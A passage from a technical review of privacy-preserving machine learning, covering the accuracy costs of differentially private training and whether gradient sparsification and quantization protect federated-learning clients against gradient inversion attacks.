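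More data lowers the chance $q$ that any one example enters a batch of a given size. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model optimally could require data from a billion people, an $\varepsilon$ of about 10 and $10^{23}$ operations. With $10^{22}$ operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with 10 billion without privacy. These figures are extrapolations, since the experiments used a fixed batch of 1,024 and BERT models of up to 778 million weights. But a refined version of the same method predicted VaultGemma's final training loss to within 1%.

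Public pre-training is the easiest way to reduce the loss of accuracy. The model first learns from public data without noise, so it needs fewer noisy steps on the private data. The guarantee doesn't cover the public data, however, and *VaultGemma* points out that private fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model has already memorised. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, also objects that common tests overstate the benefit, because researchers pre-train on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet and then treat CIFAR-10, which overlaps with them, as the private data. Ziller and colleagues avoided pre-training because ImageNet helps little with medical scans and other medical databases may be just as private.

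Even with pre-training, a model's score can drop only slightly when it has learned much less. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on Wikipedia articles written after the model's original training. They then had it write articles on the same topics and measured the share of its claims that were correct.

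| Model | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned with $\varepsilon = 8$ | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned with $\varepsilon = 16$ | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

On AI topics, private fine-tuning scored four to six points lower than the non-private version, losing most or all of the gain from fine-tuning. There were only 124 such topics, so the result for $\varepsilon = 16$ is statistically uncertain.

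### How large the loss is now

VaultGemma gives the clearest figures for private training from scratch. It compares its model with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
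| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna put VaultGemma level with non-private models from about five years earlier. This overstates its performance on HellaSwag, where it scores nine points below GPT-2. Privacy doesn't account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer training recipe. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has twice as many weights. VaultGemma did worse than both Gemma 3 and Gemma 2 2B in Ramesh and colleagues' test of factual accuracy, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of privacy.

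The large gap on TriviaQA is to be expected, since the guarantee limits the influence of each sequence. Ramesh and colleagues varied how often a fact appeared in the training data and found that a privately trained model learned it only after several repeats. With stricter privacy budgets, the model didn't learn it even at the highest frequency they tried. In return, VaultGemma produced no memorised text when Google gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked the next 50. The same test found some memorisation in every non-private Gemma model.

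Google's later work has focused on fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software library, reports private fine-tuning of models with several billion weights, but its only example of private pre-training is still VaultGemma.

Small models with very many users do better. A PyTorchKR summary (2026) of Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes a trial of next-word prediction on Google's phone keyboard, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best new model had a $\rho$ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing model. Typing speed and other key measures stayed the same. The models in that system have at most 10 million weights.

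For images, Cyffers gives an accuracy of 39.2% on ImageNet at $\varepsilon = 8$, compared with about 90% for the best non-private systems. Ziller and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because they tuned private and non-private models on the same medical data. RadImageNet has over 1.3 million scans in 165 classes, HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, and MSD Liver has 131 CT scans in which the model must outline the liver and any tumours. The Dice score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

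| Task and measure | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 20$ or 32* | $\varepsilon = 10^9$ or $10^{12}$* | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet, MCC | 0.650 | 0.688 | 0.700 | 0.708 | 0.718 |
| HAM10000, MCC | 0.156 | 0.375 | 0.428 | 0.520 | 0.517 |
| Liver, Dice | 0.428 | 0.747 | 0.791 | 0.912 | 0.916 |
| Tumour, Dice | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.297 | 0.284 |

*The larger value is for RadImageNet.

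At $\varepsilon = 1$, the model trained on over a million images kept 90% of its score, while the one trained on 10,000 kept 30%. These guarantees apply to single images, so they may be weaker for RadImageNet patients who contributed several.

### Rare cases lose the most

The loss of utility also varies within a dataset. Suppose that, late in training, a batch has 95 common examples with gradients of length 0.2 and five rare ones, which the model still gets wrong, with gradients of length 5. The rare examples supply 25 of the total length of 44, or 57%. After clipping to length 1, they supply 5 of 24, or 21%. The added noise does not depend on group size, so it also obscures a small group's signal more easily.

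In 2019, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in experiments that DP-SGD lowered accuracy more for some groups than for others, for example more for women than for men. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives this effect for small networks and traces it to clipping, imbalance in the data and differences in how strongly each group's features show up. But according to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), De Oliveira and colleagues inferred that the disparity arises mainly when researchers reuse settings tuned for non-private training.

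Tuning probably isn't the whole explanation. Ziller and colleagues chose a clipping bound separately for each $\varepsilon$, and at $\varepsilon = 20$ their model kept 86% of its score on livers but only 20% on tumours. Tumours are small and hard to outline even without noise, so this is only indirect evidence about groups of people. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) describes adaptive clipping, which adjusts the bound during training, as the leading remedy. A higher bound gives rare examples more influence on training, but it also adds noise for every group.

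### Reconstruction at a very large ε

In the medical results, almost no accuracy is lost when $\varepsilon$ is $10^9$ or more. The formal guarantee rules out practically nothing at that level, but Ziller and colleagues found that the remaining noise still stopped a reconstruction attack completely.

Ziller and colleagues considered a malicious server that places an extra linear layer at the front of the network and sets the batch size to one, so that simple division recovers the image. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its SSIM with the original was above 0.8. The attack recovered every image in all three datasets without noise, but none with enough noise to give $\varepsilon = 10^9$, or $10^{12}$ for RadImageNet.

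One reason is that $\varepsilon$ rises much faster than the noise falls. In the attack setting on RadImageNet, raising $\varepsilon$ from 8 to $10^{12}$ reduced $\sigma$ only about sixfold, from 0.34 to 0.054.

Another reason is that a picture contains far more information than a yes-or-no answer about membership. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, turned this into a proof. They consider an attacker who knows every training example except one. A mechanism with privacy loss $\rho$ can reveal at most $\rho$ units of information about the missing example (one unit is about 1.4 bits), and an accurate copy requires a certain minimum. If the example consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, their bound simplifies to

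$$\frac{\text{expected squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{expected squared error of guessing the average}} \;\ge\; e^{-2\rho/d}.$$

For a small colour picture, which has $d = 3{,}072$ values, setting $\rho = 100$ means the error can't fall below 94% of a blind guess's error. But the same $\rho$ corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 168 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, which is useless against membership inference, where protection fades once $\rho$ is much above 1.

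Neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to match, so their values aren't independent. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that the relevant $d$ is the number of directions in which the data actually vary. If that number were 50, the bound at $\rho = 100$ would allow an error of 2%. They also built an attack on private linear regression that succeeds once $\rho$ is well above $d$. On pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the transition occurred where they predicted. Nobody has shown that reconstruction becomes possible at the same point for deep networks.

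This theory supports budgets in the tens or hundreds for detailed images. It doesn't support $10^9$, which is thousands of times the number of values in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. At that budget, the case for protection rests on the failure of one attack, which relies on division and is easy for noise to disrupt. The attacker didn't try to remove the noise or use an image prior. Schwethelm, Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues later attacked DP-SGD with diffusion models in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024). They found that realistic image priors strongly affect reconstruction and that existing bounds model this risk poorly.

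### Whether a very large ε counts as protection

Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent, since even a very weak privacy budget is better than none. They also warn that future attacks may be more effective and that their results don't justify arbitrarily large budgets.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, argue that the differential privacy guarantee becomes meaningless at large $\varepsilon$. Any protection then comes from the noise itself, and testing afterwards is the only way to know how much protection there is. Differential privacy was attractive because it made such tests unnecessary. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that organisations may also use the label to imply a guarantee they don't have.

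Cyffers replies that the same $\varepsilon$ means different things for different secrets. One example is a survey program that reports each person's true answer with some probability and otherwise picks another answer at random. For a yes-or-no question, $\varepsilon = 1.1$ lets the program report the truth 75% of the time. If the answer is one of 3,790 emoji, the same $\varepsilon$ allows the truth only 0.08% of the time, and reaching 75% takes an $\varepsilon$ of 9.33. Cyffers also argues that dismissing large budgets pushes people towards defences with no guarantee, which may fail when someone processes the output further or combines several releases.

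Both sides are right, but about different privacy budgets. When $\rho$ is well below the effective dimension of the data, it is mathematically impossible for any attack to reconstruct the data accurately, so "protection" is a fair word even if membership is exposed. At $\varepsilon = 10^9$, the evidence for protection is that a particular attack failed, as it is for noise with no privacy accounting, and knowing which attack failed is more informative than knowing $\varepsilon$. Neither kind of evidence helps when the secret has only a few possible values. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the survey program could report a yes-or-no diagnosis correctly 99.97% of the time. Membership can also be such a secret, for instance when everyone in the training data has the same disease.

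## Sending only part of the gradient

A client can send a few entries of its gradient exactly and set the rest to zero, instead of adding noise to every entry. Engineers developed this method, called sparsification or pruning, to save bandwidth. Models still train well with it, and early tests suggested that it also stopped attacks, but later attacks recovered private data from the remaining entries.

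### Choosing which entries to send

In top-k sparsification, the client sends the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, along with their positions. In threshold sparsification, it sends every entry whose absolute value is above a fixed threshold, so it sends fewer as the gradient shrinks. In random-k sparsification, it sends $k$ entries chosen at random. Top-k is the standard choice, and $k$ can be very small. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) mentions a system that sends 0.3% of the entries.

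Suppose the gradient is (5, 2, 1, −1). Its squared length is 25 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 31. Keeping only the largest entry gives (5, 0, 0, 0), which retains 25/31, or 81%, of the squared length. The cosine with the full gradient is $5/\sqrt{31} \approx 0.90$. For a small step, the loss falls in proportion to the inner product of the gradient and the update. This is 25 instead of 31, so the client gets 81% of the progress by sending a quarter of the entries. An entry picked at random would retain 25% of the squared length on average.

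The benefit of keeping the largest entries depends on how unequal the entries are. If the entries of a large gradient followed a bell curve, the largest 10% would account for 44% of the squared length, giving a cosine similarity of 0.66 with the full gradient. The largest 1% would account for 8%, giving a cosine similarity of 0.29, while a random 1% would account for only 1%. Different clients also tend to keep different entries, so averaging many sparse updates recovers some of what each one omits. The error from pruning also shrinks as the gradient does, unlike noise of a fixed size.

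### Why the large entries help the attacker

The entries that matter most to training also tend to reveal the most. *Revisiting Gradient Pruning* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason for this: top-k pruning leaves the gradient close to the original, so an attacker who matches the pruned gradient nearly matches the true one.

Large entries also reveal the label. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights for each class. The error for a class is the probability the model assigns to it, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct, the errors are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The errors always sum to zero, so the correct class's error is as large in magnitude as all the others combined. Each row of the gradient is the class's error times the layer's input, so the correct class's row is the largest. Top-k therefore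 tends to keep the row that identifies the label, and that row also contains a scaled copy of the network's internal summary of the picture.

### Error feedback

Dropping the same small entries round after round can add up to a large error. Error feedback corrects this. The client stores what it didn't send, $e_t$, and adds it to the next gradient before choosing the entries to send:

$$p_t = g_t + e_t, \qquad \text{send } \mathrm{top}_k(p_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = p_t - \mathrm{top}_k(p_t)$$

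Suppose the gradient is (5, 2, 1, −1) in every round and the client sends one entry each time.

| Round | Gradient plus stored entries | Sent | Stored for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, 1, −1) | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 1, −1) |
| 2 | (5, 4, 2, −2) | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 2, −2) |
| 3 | (5, 6, 3, −3) | (0, 6, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 3, −3) |
| 4 | (10, 2, 4, −4) | (10, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 4, −4) |

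The client withholds the 2 in rounds one and two, then sends 6 in round three, the full amount for all three rounds. Without error feedback, the server would never receive anything for the last three positions. Error feedback restores accuracy because the client sends the withheld values later instead of discarding them.

The server can also add up the updates. After three rounds it has received (10, 6, 0, 0), while the three gradients sum to (15, 6, 3, −3). The cosine similarity between these two vectors is 0.95, up from 0.90 for a single round. In real training, however, the weights change between rounds and each gradient usually comes from a different batch. A delayed entry therefore mixes contributions from several batches, which may make any one picture harder to recover.

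It is unclear how much this helps an attacker. In *PriPrune*, Chu, Yang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the information that pruned updates reveal about one client's data. The bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but actual leakage could grow much more slowly. In their experiments, they attacked one round at a time, and they knew of no practical gradient inversion attack that combined rounds. Such attacks now exist in other settings. The malicious server in *No More Guessing* narrows its search over successive rounds, and the attack in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* uses every noisy gradient released during training, but neither attack targets error feedback.

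### The claim that pruning is a free defence

Zhu and colleagues tested their 2019 attack on gradients with 1% to 70% of the entries removed. Removing up to 10% had almost no effect on the attack. At 20% the reconstructed images had obvious artefacts, and beyond that they were unrecognisable. Earlier work on compression had removed more than 99% of the entries without losing accuracy, using techniques like error feedback. Zhu and colleagues concluded that compression was a practical way to prevent leakage, and it seemed to do so without reducing accuracy.

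The evidence for privacy and the evidence for accuracy came from different experiments. Zhu and colleagues attacked networks with random weights and took the accuracy result from the earlier work.

Their attack also treated the zeros as part of the true gradient. In the four-entry example, the correct picture produces (5, 2, 1, −1), but the attack compares this with (5, 0, 0, 0). The squared distance is 6, so a wrong picture can score better than the correct one. An attacker who compares only the entry the client sent gets a distance of zero for the correct picture. The Grab attack on BERT used this approach to recover about 86% of the words with 99% of the gradient removed.

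Pruning 99% of a ResNet-18's 11.2 million gradient entries still leaves the attacker with 112,000, or about 36 for every value in a small colour picture. Many of the equations these entries provide may be redundant, but pruning at this rate doesn't by itself leave the attacker with too few.

Chu and colleagues also exploited the zeros when they attacked pruned models, in which clients remove some of the model's weights. The server estimates the gradient by subtracting a client's previous weights from its new ones. The attack uses the zeros to infer which weights were removed, then sets the estimated gradient to zero at those positions, which brings the estimate closer to the client's true gradient. It extracted more information than an ordinary gradient inversion attack at every pruning rate they tried. Heavier pruning still reduced leakage, most clearly once it removed more than half of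 the weights.

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, reduced the number of unknowns instead. Their attacker searches over a compressed version of the picture, such as a smaller copy. It expands each guess to full size before computing its gradient, and cleans up the result in a final step. The server in their tests is honest-but-curious, and clients may take several local steps. They found that top-k sparsification may not be an effective defence and argued against treating privacy as a by-product of compression.

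*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* shows that how well pruning protects data depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10, removing 90% of the gradient entries cut the SSIM of the attack that Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2020 from 0.47 to 0.04. It cut the SSIM of the generative attack CI-Net, the strongest in the paper, only from 0.99 to 0.85. Pruning worked much better against CI-Net on ImageNet, where SSIM fell from 0.65 to 0.11. The networks used sigmoid activations, which make inversion easier.

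The evidence for pruning against malicious servers is also mixed. Some of these servers recover an example by subtracting the gradients of neighbouring neurons, and pruning can remove the entries they need. In Xue and colleagues' tests, keeping only the top 20% of gradient entries reduced the SSIM of one such attack's reconstructions from 0.93 to 0.04. But Gong and colleagues report that their newer attack remains effective under sparsification.

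### When pruning reaches the same final loss

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* proves that, for a strongly convex loss, plain gradient descent reaches the same final loss with pruning as without it. This follows from the formula for the floor under noise, $\eta l M/(2c\mu)$. Top-k pruning adds no random noise, so $M = 0$ and the floor disappears.

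Pruning can still slow training. The surviving share of the gradient, $\mu$, is 0.81 in the four-entry example, but the theorem can guarantee only that $\mu$ is at least the share of entries kept. The paper's proof uses the share removed instead, which appears to be a slip and doesn't change the conclusion. If a client keeps 1% of the entries, the guaranteed progress per step can be 100 times smaller than without pruning.

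The theorem also assumes a single gradient, but federated learning can involve several clients, each with its own. Suppose one client's gradient is (4, 1) and another's is (−4, 1). Their average is (0, 1), so the loss can still fall. If each client sends only its largest entry, the server receives 4 and −4 for the same position. These cancel and training stops, even if the loss is strongly convex. With error feedback, each client accumulates the withheld 1s and sends their sum by the fifth round.

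In the same paper's experiments, removing 90% of the gradient entries lowered deep networks' accuracy from 91.2% to 89.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.2% to 86.1% on chest X-rays. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the networks aren't convex, training ends after a limited number of steps, and test accuracy is a different measure from training loss. The experiments also used three clients and small random batches, and the paper's pruning rule discards the dropped entries instead of storing them.

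With error feedback, the loss of accuracy can be very small. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients whose data had the same distribution. Keeping the top 20% of the gradient gave an accuracy of 93.4%, compared with 93.6% without a defence. Accuracy could fall further when clients have very different data.

### Removing the largest entries as well

If large entries leak the most, the client can withhold them too. Xue and colleagues' method, dual gradient pruning, removes the largest 5% and the smallest 75% of entries in each layer and sends the remaining 20%. Removing a large entry moves the gradient much further from the original than removing a small one. Removing many small entries saves bandwidth and disrupts malicious servers. Error feedback compensates for the lost entries. Without it, the models trained poorly and some failed to converge.

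| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM, Geiping and colleagues' attack | SSIM, GradInversion attack | SSIM, malicious server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.62% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Top-k, 20% kept | 93.44% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Dual pruning, 20% kept | 93.40% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Dual pruning was far more private than top-k at nearly the same accuracy. Top-k reached similar privacy only when it removed more than 95% of the entries, and its accuracy was then lower. Removing more of the large entries in dual pruning improved privacy but reduced accuracy. When Xue and colleagues raised the share from 5% to 20%, while still sending 20% of the gradient, SSIM fell from 0.29 to 0.23 and accuracy fell from 93.40% to 92.82%.

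Chu and colleagues found the same pattern in pruned models. Withholding the weights with the largest gradients improved privacy the most and hurt accuracy the most. Much of the accuracy returned when clients kept those weights for their own local training. The researchers' full method, which also adjusts how much to withhold, cut one measure of leakage on handwritten characters from 0.22 to 0.12 with no loss of accuracy.

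The theory behind dual pruning is weaker than these results. Xue and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that pruning always leaves at least a fixed share of the squared length. Suppose a client has the gradient (5, 2, 1, −1) and, every round, withholds the largest entry and sends the next largest. If the gradient stays the same, the withheld 5 accumulates to 10, then 15, and is never sent because it remains the largest. The share that survives shrinks towards zero, which breaks the assumption. Real gradients fluctuate, so withheld entries can eventually be sent, which may be why training worked in the experiments.

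The privacy result also depends on the attack. Xue and colleagues used existing attacks, none designed for dual pruning. When *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* tested the method with CI-Net on CIFAR-10, the SSIM was 0.81, slightly below the 0.85 for ordinary pruning. The gap was larger on FSIM, a score that compares edges and similar features, with 0.63 for dual pruning and 0.91 for ordinary pruning. Accuracy with dual pruning was 89.5%, about 1.7 points below the undefended model. On chest X-rays, CI-Net's SSIM was 0.85 against dual pruning and 0.36 against ordinary pruning, so removing the largest entries doesn't reliably help.

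### What the positions reveal

The positions of the kept entries can reveal a client's labels even if nobody can read the values. *OLIVE* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) demonstrated this on a server that combines updates inside protected hardware. The hardware encrypts the values, but the server can see which memory addresses the program uses, and these correspond to the positions.

The attacker needs some labelled test data. For each label, it computes a gradient at the current weights and records the positions of the largest entries. It then looks for the labels whose positions best match the client's. A simple overlap score worked about as well as a neural network on most of the datasets.

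In one test, each client held images from two of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. When clients sent only the largest 1.25% of their gradient entries, the attack identified the labels with about 90% accuracy or better. At 0.3%, it succeeded almost every time. Stronger sparsification leaked more because the few largest entries are the most specific to a label. The attack identified the full set of labels less reliably when clients held more of them.

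The attacker needed little data or time to infer labels. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, ten test images per label were enough. Most tests covered only three rounds, and a neural network given all the rounds together did no better than one applied to each round separately.

These experiments recovered only labels, not images, but labels can also be sensitive. If a hospital's images are labelled by diagnosis, knowing which labels are present may reveal a patient's disease. Rounding the gradient values doesn't help, because it leaves their positions unchanged.

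Random-k avoids the problem because its positions don't depend on the data. But it is less accurate than top-k, especially when clients send less than 1% of their entries, and the values it sends can still leak information. The alternative is to keep top-k and hide the positions. *Private Read-Update-Write with Controllable Information Leakage for Storage-Efficient Federated Learning* (2023) does this by shuffling the position numbers. Xu and colleagues split each sparse update among three servers so that no single server sees the values or the positions. They also add noise to protect the trained model, and report accuracy comparable to private training without sparsification.

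## Rounding the gradient to fewer bits

A client can also send every entry at lower precision instead of dropping some. Computers usually store each gradient entry in 32 bits. Quantization rounds the entry to one of a few allowed values, called levels, which take fewer bits to store. With 8 bits there can be 256 levels, and with 2 bits there can be four. Careful rounding reduces accuracy by almost nothing, but it hides the data only from attacks that don't account for it, unless the rounding is random enough to satisfy differential privacy. Rounding that random reduces accuracy about as much as adding noise does.

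### Three ways to round

Suppose the levels are a distance $h$ apart. Deterministic rounding picks the nearest one:

$$Q_{\text{det}}(g_i) = h \cdot \mathrm{round}(g_i/h)$$

Stochastic rounding chooses at random between the level just below the entry, $\ell$, and the level just above it, $\ell + h$. The closer level is more likely:

$$Q_{\text{sto}}(g_i) = \begin{cases} \ell + h & \text{with probability } (g_i - \ell)/h \\ \ell & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

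Sign-only gradients go furthest. The client sends $\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which is +1 or −1 and takes one bit.

If a gradient entry is 0.3 and the allowed levels are 0 and 1, deterministic rounding always gives 0. When 100 clients have this entry, the server receives 100 zeros, and averaging can't recover the 0.3. Stochastic rounding gives 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so the expected value is 0.3 and the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the 100 clients round independently, the server's average has an expected value of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.046. A client that sends only the sign sends +1 for this entry, the same as it would for 0.001.

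Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues (2016), in *QSGD*, tied the levels to the length of the gradient. The client divides the size of each entry by that length, rounds the result stochastically to a multiple of $1/s$, and scales it back up:

$$Q_s(g_i) = \|g\| \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \cdot \xi_i,$$

where $\xi_i$ is the rounded value of $|g_i|/\|g\|$. The spacing is then $h = \|g\|/s$.

### How rounding affects training

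Stochastic rounding adds variance to the gradients, which slows training. In Alistarh and colleagues' bound for convex losses, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to this variance when it is the main obstacle to convergence.

Bias is a different problem because it can move the model the wrong way. Suppose three clients have gradients of +4, −1 and −1 along some direction. Their average is about +0.67, but the average of their signs is about −0.33. Error feedback, which the early one-bit method 1BitSGD used, can correct some of this bias.

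Each bit removed roughly doubles the spacing $h$. Deterministic rounding has an error of at most $h/2$, and stochastic rounding has a variance of at most $h^2/4$, so removing one bit roughly doubles the largest possible bias and roughly quadruples the largest possible variance.

For a gradient with $m$ entries, Alistarh and colleagues proved that the total variance of their method is at most

$$\min\left(\frac{m}{s^2}, \frac{\sqrt{m}}{s}\right)\|g\|^2.$$

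The bound on the variance can be very large for a whole network, so in practice the gradient was split into groups and each group was rounded separately. With groups of 512 entries and 4 bits, the bound is 1.41 times the gradient's squared length. Like the error from pruning, the variance shrinks along with a client's gradient, so rounding does less harm late in training.

In their experiments, the image classifier AlexNet reached 60.05% accuracy on ImageNet with 4-bit gradients and 59.50% with 32-bit ones. A 152-layer network scored 76.74% with 8 bits and 77.0% with 32. Accuracy fell by 1.73 points in a test with 2 bits. With 4 bits and groups 16 times larger, it fell by 0.68 points, so accuracy depends on which levels are used as well as how many. These networks trained on several processors in one machine, which is easier than training on clients with very different data.

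### Why few bits don't hide the data

A 2-bit gradient of a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights contains about 22 million bits. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. The gradient is therefore about 900 times as large as the image, and the signs alone would be about 450 times as large. So a low number of bits per entry isn't evidence that the gradient has lost the information in the image. The gradient's size doesn't prove that an attacker can recover the image either, since many of the bits may be redundant.

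The client would have to send far less to guarantee protection by message size alone. The coarsest version of QSGD, with $s = 1$ and no groups, comes close. It leaves at most about 3,350 nonzero entries on average, and their positions and signs take roughly 47,000 bits, the size of two CIFAR-10 images. But if the original entries are all of similar size, the variance is about 3,300 times the squared length of the gradient, which is around 300 times the variance of the Gaussian noise in the earlier ResNet-18 example, where $\sigma$ was 0.001.

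At ordinary settings, rounding can protect the data only by making the attacker's search harder. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* and similar attacks look for a picture whose gradient equals the shared one. *Learning to Invert* (2022) points out that this is the wrong goal when the client shares only the gradient's signs. If the true entry is 0.02, the client sends +1, and the attack penalises the correct picture for the 0.98 difference. Taking the sign of the dummy gradient doesn't help, because small changes to the dummy picture usually leave every sign the same and so don't show which way to adjust it.

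For a single image, the attacker can instead penalise only the gradient entries with the wrong sign, so that the correct image has a penalty of zero. This method fails if the client takes the signs of each example's gradient and then averages them. *Learning to Invert* handles such cases by training a network to reconstruct data from defended gradients, but Luo, Yau and Song (2025), in *SVDefense*, object that its attacker needs access to data like the victim's.

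The same idea works with more levels. If the levels are whole numbers and the client rounds deterministically, a 0 means that the entry was between −0.5 and 0.5, so the attacker can penalise only candidates whose entry falls outside that range. Stochastic rounding is even easier to handle because its errors average to zero, so the attacker can treat them as noise and look for the picture with the closest gradient. Yue and colleagues conclude from their attack that methods including QSGD may not be effective defences. A malicious server can also use other attacks. Gong and colleagues used one to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from quantized gradients in batches of 32, with better results at higher precision.

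### Tests with 16 and 8 bits

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues also tested rounding on the CIFAR-100 classifier they had used to test noise. Its accuracy without a defence was 76.3%. Rounding to 16-bit formats (float16 and bfloat16) did not stop the attack, and the reported 16-bit accuracy was 76.1%. Rounding to 8-bit integers stopped the attack but cut accuracy to 53.7%.

Alistarh and colleagues lost almost nothing at 8 bits, so rounding to 8 bits doesn't have to lose 22.6 points. The choice of levels may explain the difference. Suppose one set of 8-bit levels covers a whole ResNet-18 gradient of length 1, whose largest entry is 0.1. The levels are then about 0.0008 apart, and deterministic rounding turns every entry smaller than 0.0004 into zero. A typical entry is only 0.0003, so the rounding amounts to heavy pruning.

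Rounding to 16 bits can still defeat an attack that is sensitive to small errors. Kalikman and colleagues compared TIGER, their attack on language models, with an older attack, DAGER, using gradients in bfloat16. Both attacks use the subspace that contains the vectors of the private tokens. DAGER tests each candidate token against strict cutoffs and, in the first layer, rejects any token whose distance from the subspace exceeds 0.00001. Rounding to bfloat16 can change a gradient entry by up to 0.4%, enough to make these tests unreliable. TIGER adds up the distances over 15 layers and searches for the text with the smallest total, so a small error in each layer matters much less.

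| Attack and model | Words recovered, 32 bits | Words recovered, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| DAGER, Gemma-3-4B | 90.6% | 0% |
| TIGER, Gemma-3-4B | 99.1% | 94.5% |
| TIGER, EmbeddingGemma-300M | 72.2% | 65.5% |

### Mixing precisions and hiding the scale

Some defences try to hide from the attacker what the rounded numbers mean. Ovi, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Mixed Precision Quantization to Tackle Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning*, rounded some layers to 8 bits and others to 16, and varied the rule for choosing the range of values. They trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with 15 clients.

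| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.1% | 86.8% | 60.0% |
| Mixed precision | 96.7% | 85.2% | 58.9% |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 89.9% | 79.5% | 38.4% |

A standard attack recovered images within 40 steps from ordinary gradients but found nothing in 450 steps when run directly on the quantized integers. However, the server in this design converts the integers back to ordinary gradients before averaging, and Ovi and colleagues show that an image recovered from the converted gradients has only slight background noise. The defence can therefore hinder an eavesdropper who doesn't know the scale, but not an honest-but-curious server. The comparison with differential privacy is also uneven, since $\varepsilon = 1$ limits every possible attack, not only those tested.

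*Mixed Quantization Enabled Federated Learning to Tackle Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Ovi, Dey and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version that keeps the ranges and rules secret from the server, which averages the integers directly. The defence lowered the PSNR of the 2019 attack from 55.3 to 8.2 decibels, and that of Geiping and colleagues' attack from 23.3 to 7.9. But averaging integers with different scales can give wrong results. Suppose the same entry is 1 in one client's gradient and −0.1 in another's, and is the largest in magnitude in both. Each client scales its largest entry to a magnitude of 127, so the server receives 127 and −127 and computes an average of 0 instead of 0.45. The 2023 paper reports the same three accuracies for its defence as the 2022 paper, in which the server did convert the integers, so it is unclear how hiding the scales affects accuracy.

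Ovi and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to try $r^L$ combinations for $r$ rounding rules and $L$ layers, which is only 243 for three rules and the five layers of LeNet-5. The attacker may not need to try any, because the client in the 2022 algorithm multiplies each entry by a scale factor and rounds, which roughly preserves the direction of each layer's gradient. An attack that compared directions layer by layer could ignore the unknown scales, but neither paper tests one. After testing other defences against attackers who knew how they worked, Luo and colleagues concluded that a defence should change every entry in a way that the attacker can't reverse. Mixed precision changes nearly every entry, but anyone with the scales can largely undo it.

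### Random rounding with a privacy guarantee

Ordinary stochastic rounding doesn't satisfy differential privacy. With levels at 0, 1 and 2, an entry of 0.3 can become 0 or 1, and an entry of 1.6 can become 1 or 2. An observer who sees a 2 can rule out 0.3, which no finite $\varepsilon$ allows when $\delta = 0$.

Youn, Ziani and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Quantization is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, solve this by making the levels random too. For each gradient entry, the client does the following:

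1. Clip the entry to between $-c$ and $c$.
2. Extend the range by $\Delta$ on each side and place $r$ evenly spaced levels across it. With $c = \Delta = 1$ and $r = 5$, the levels are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.
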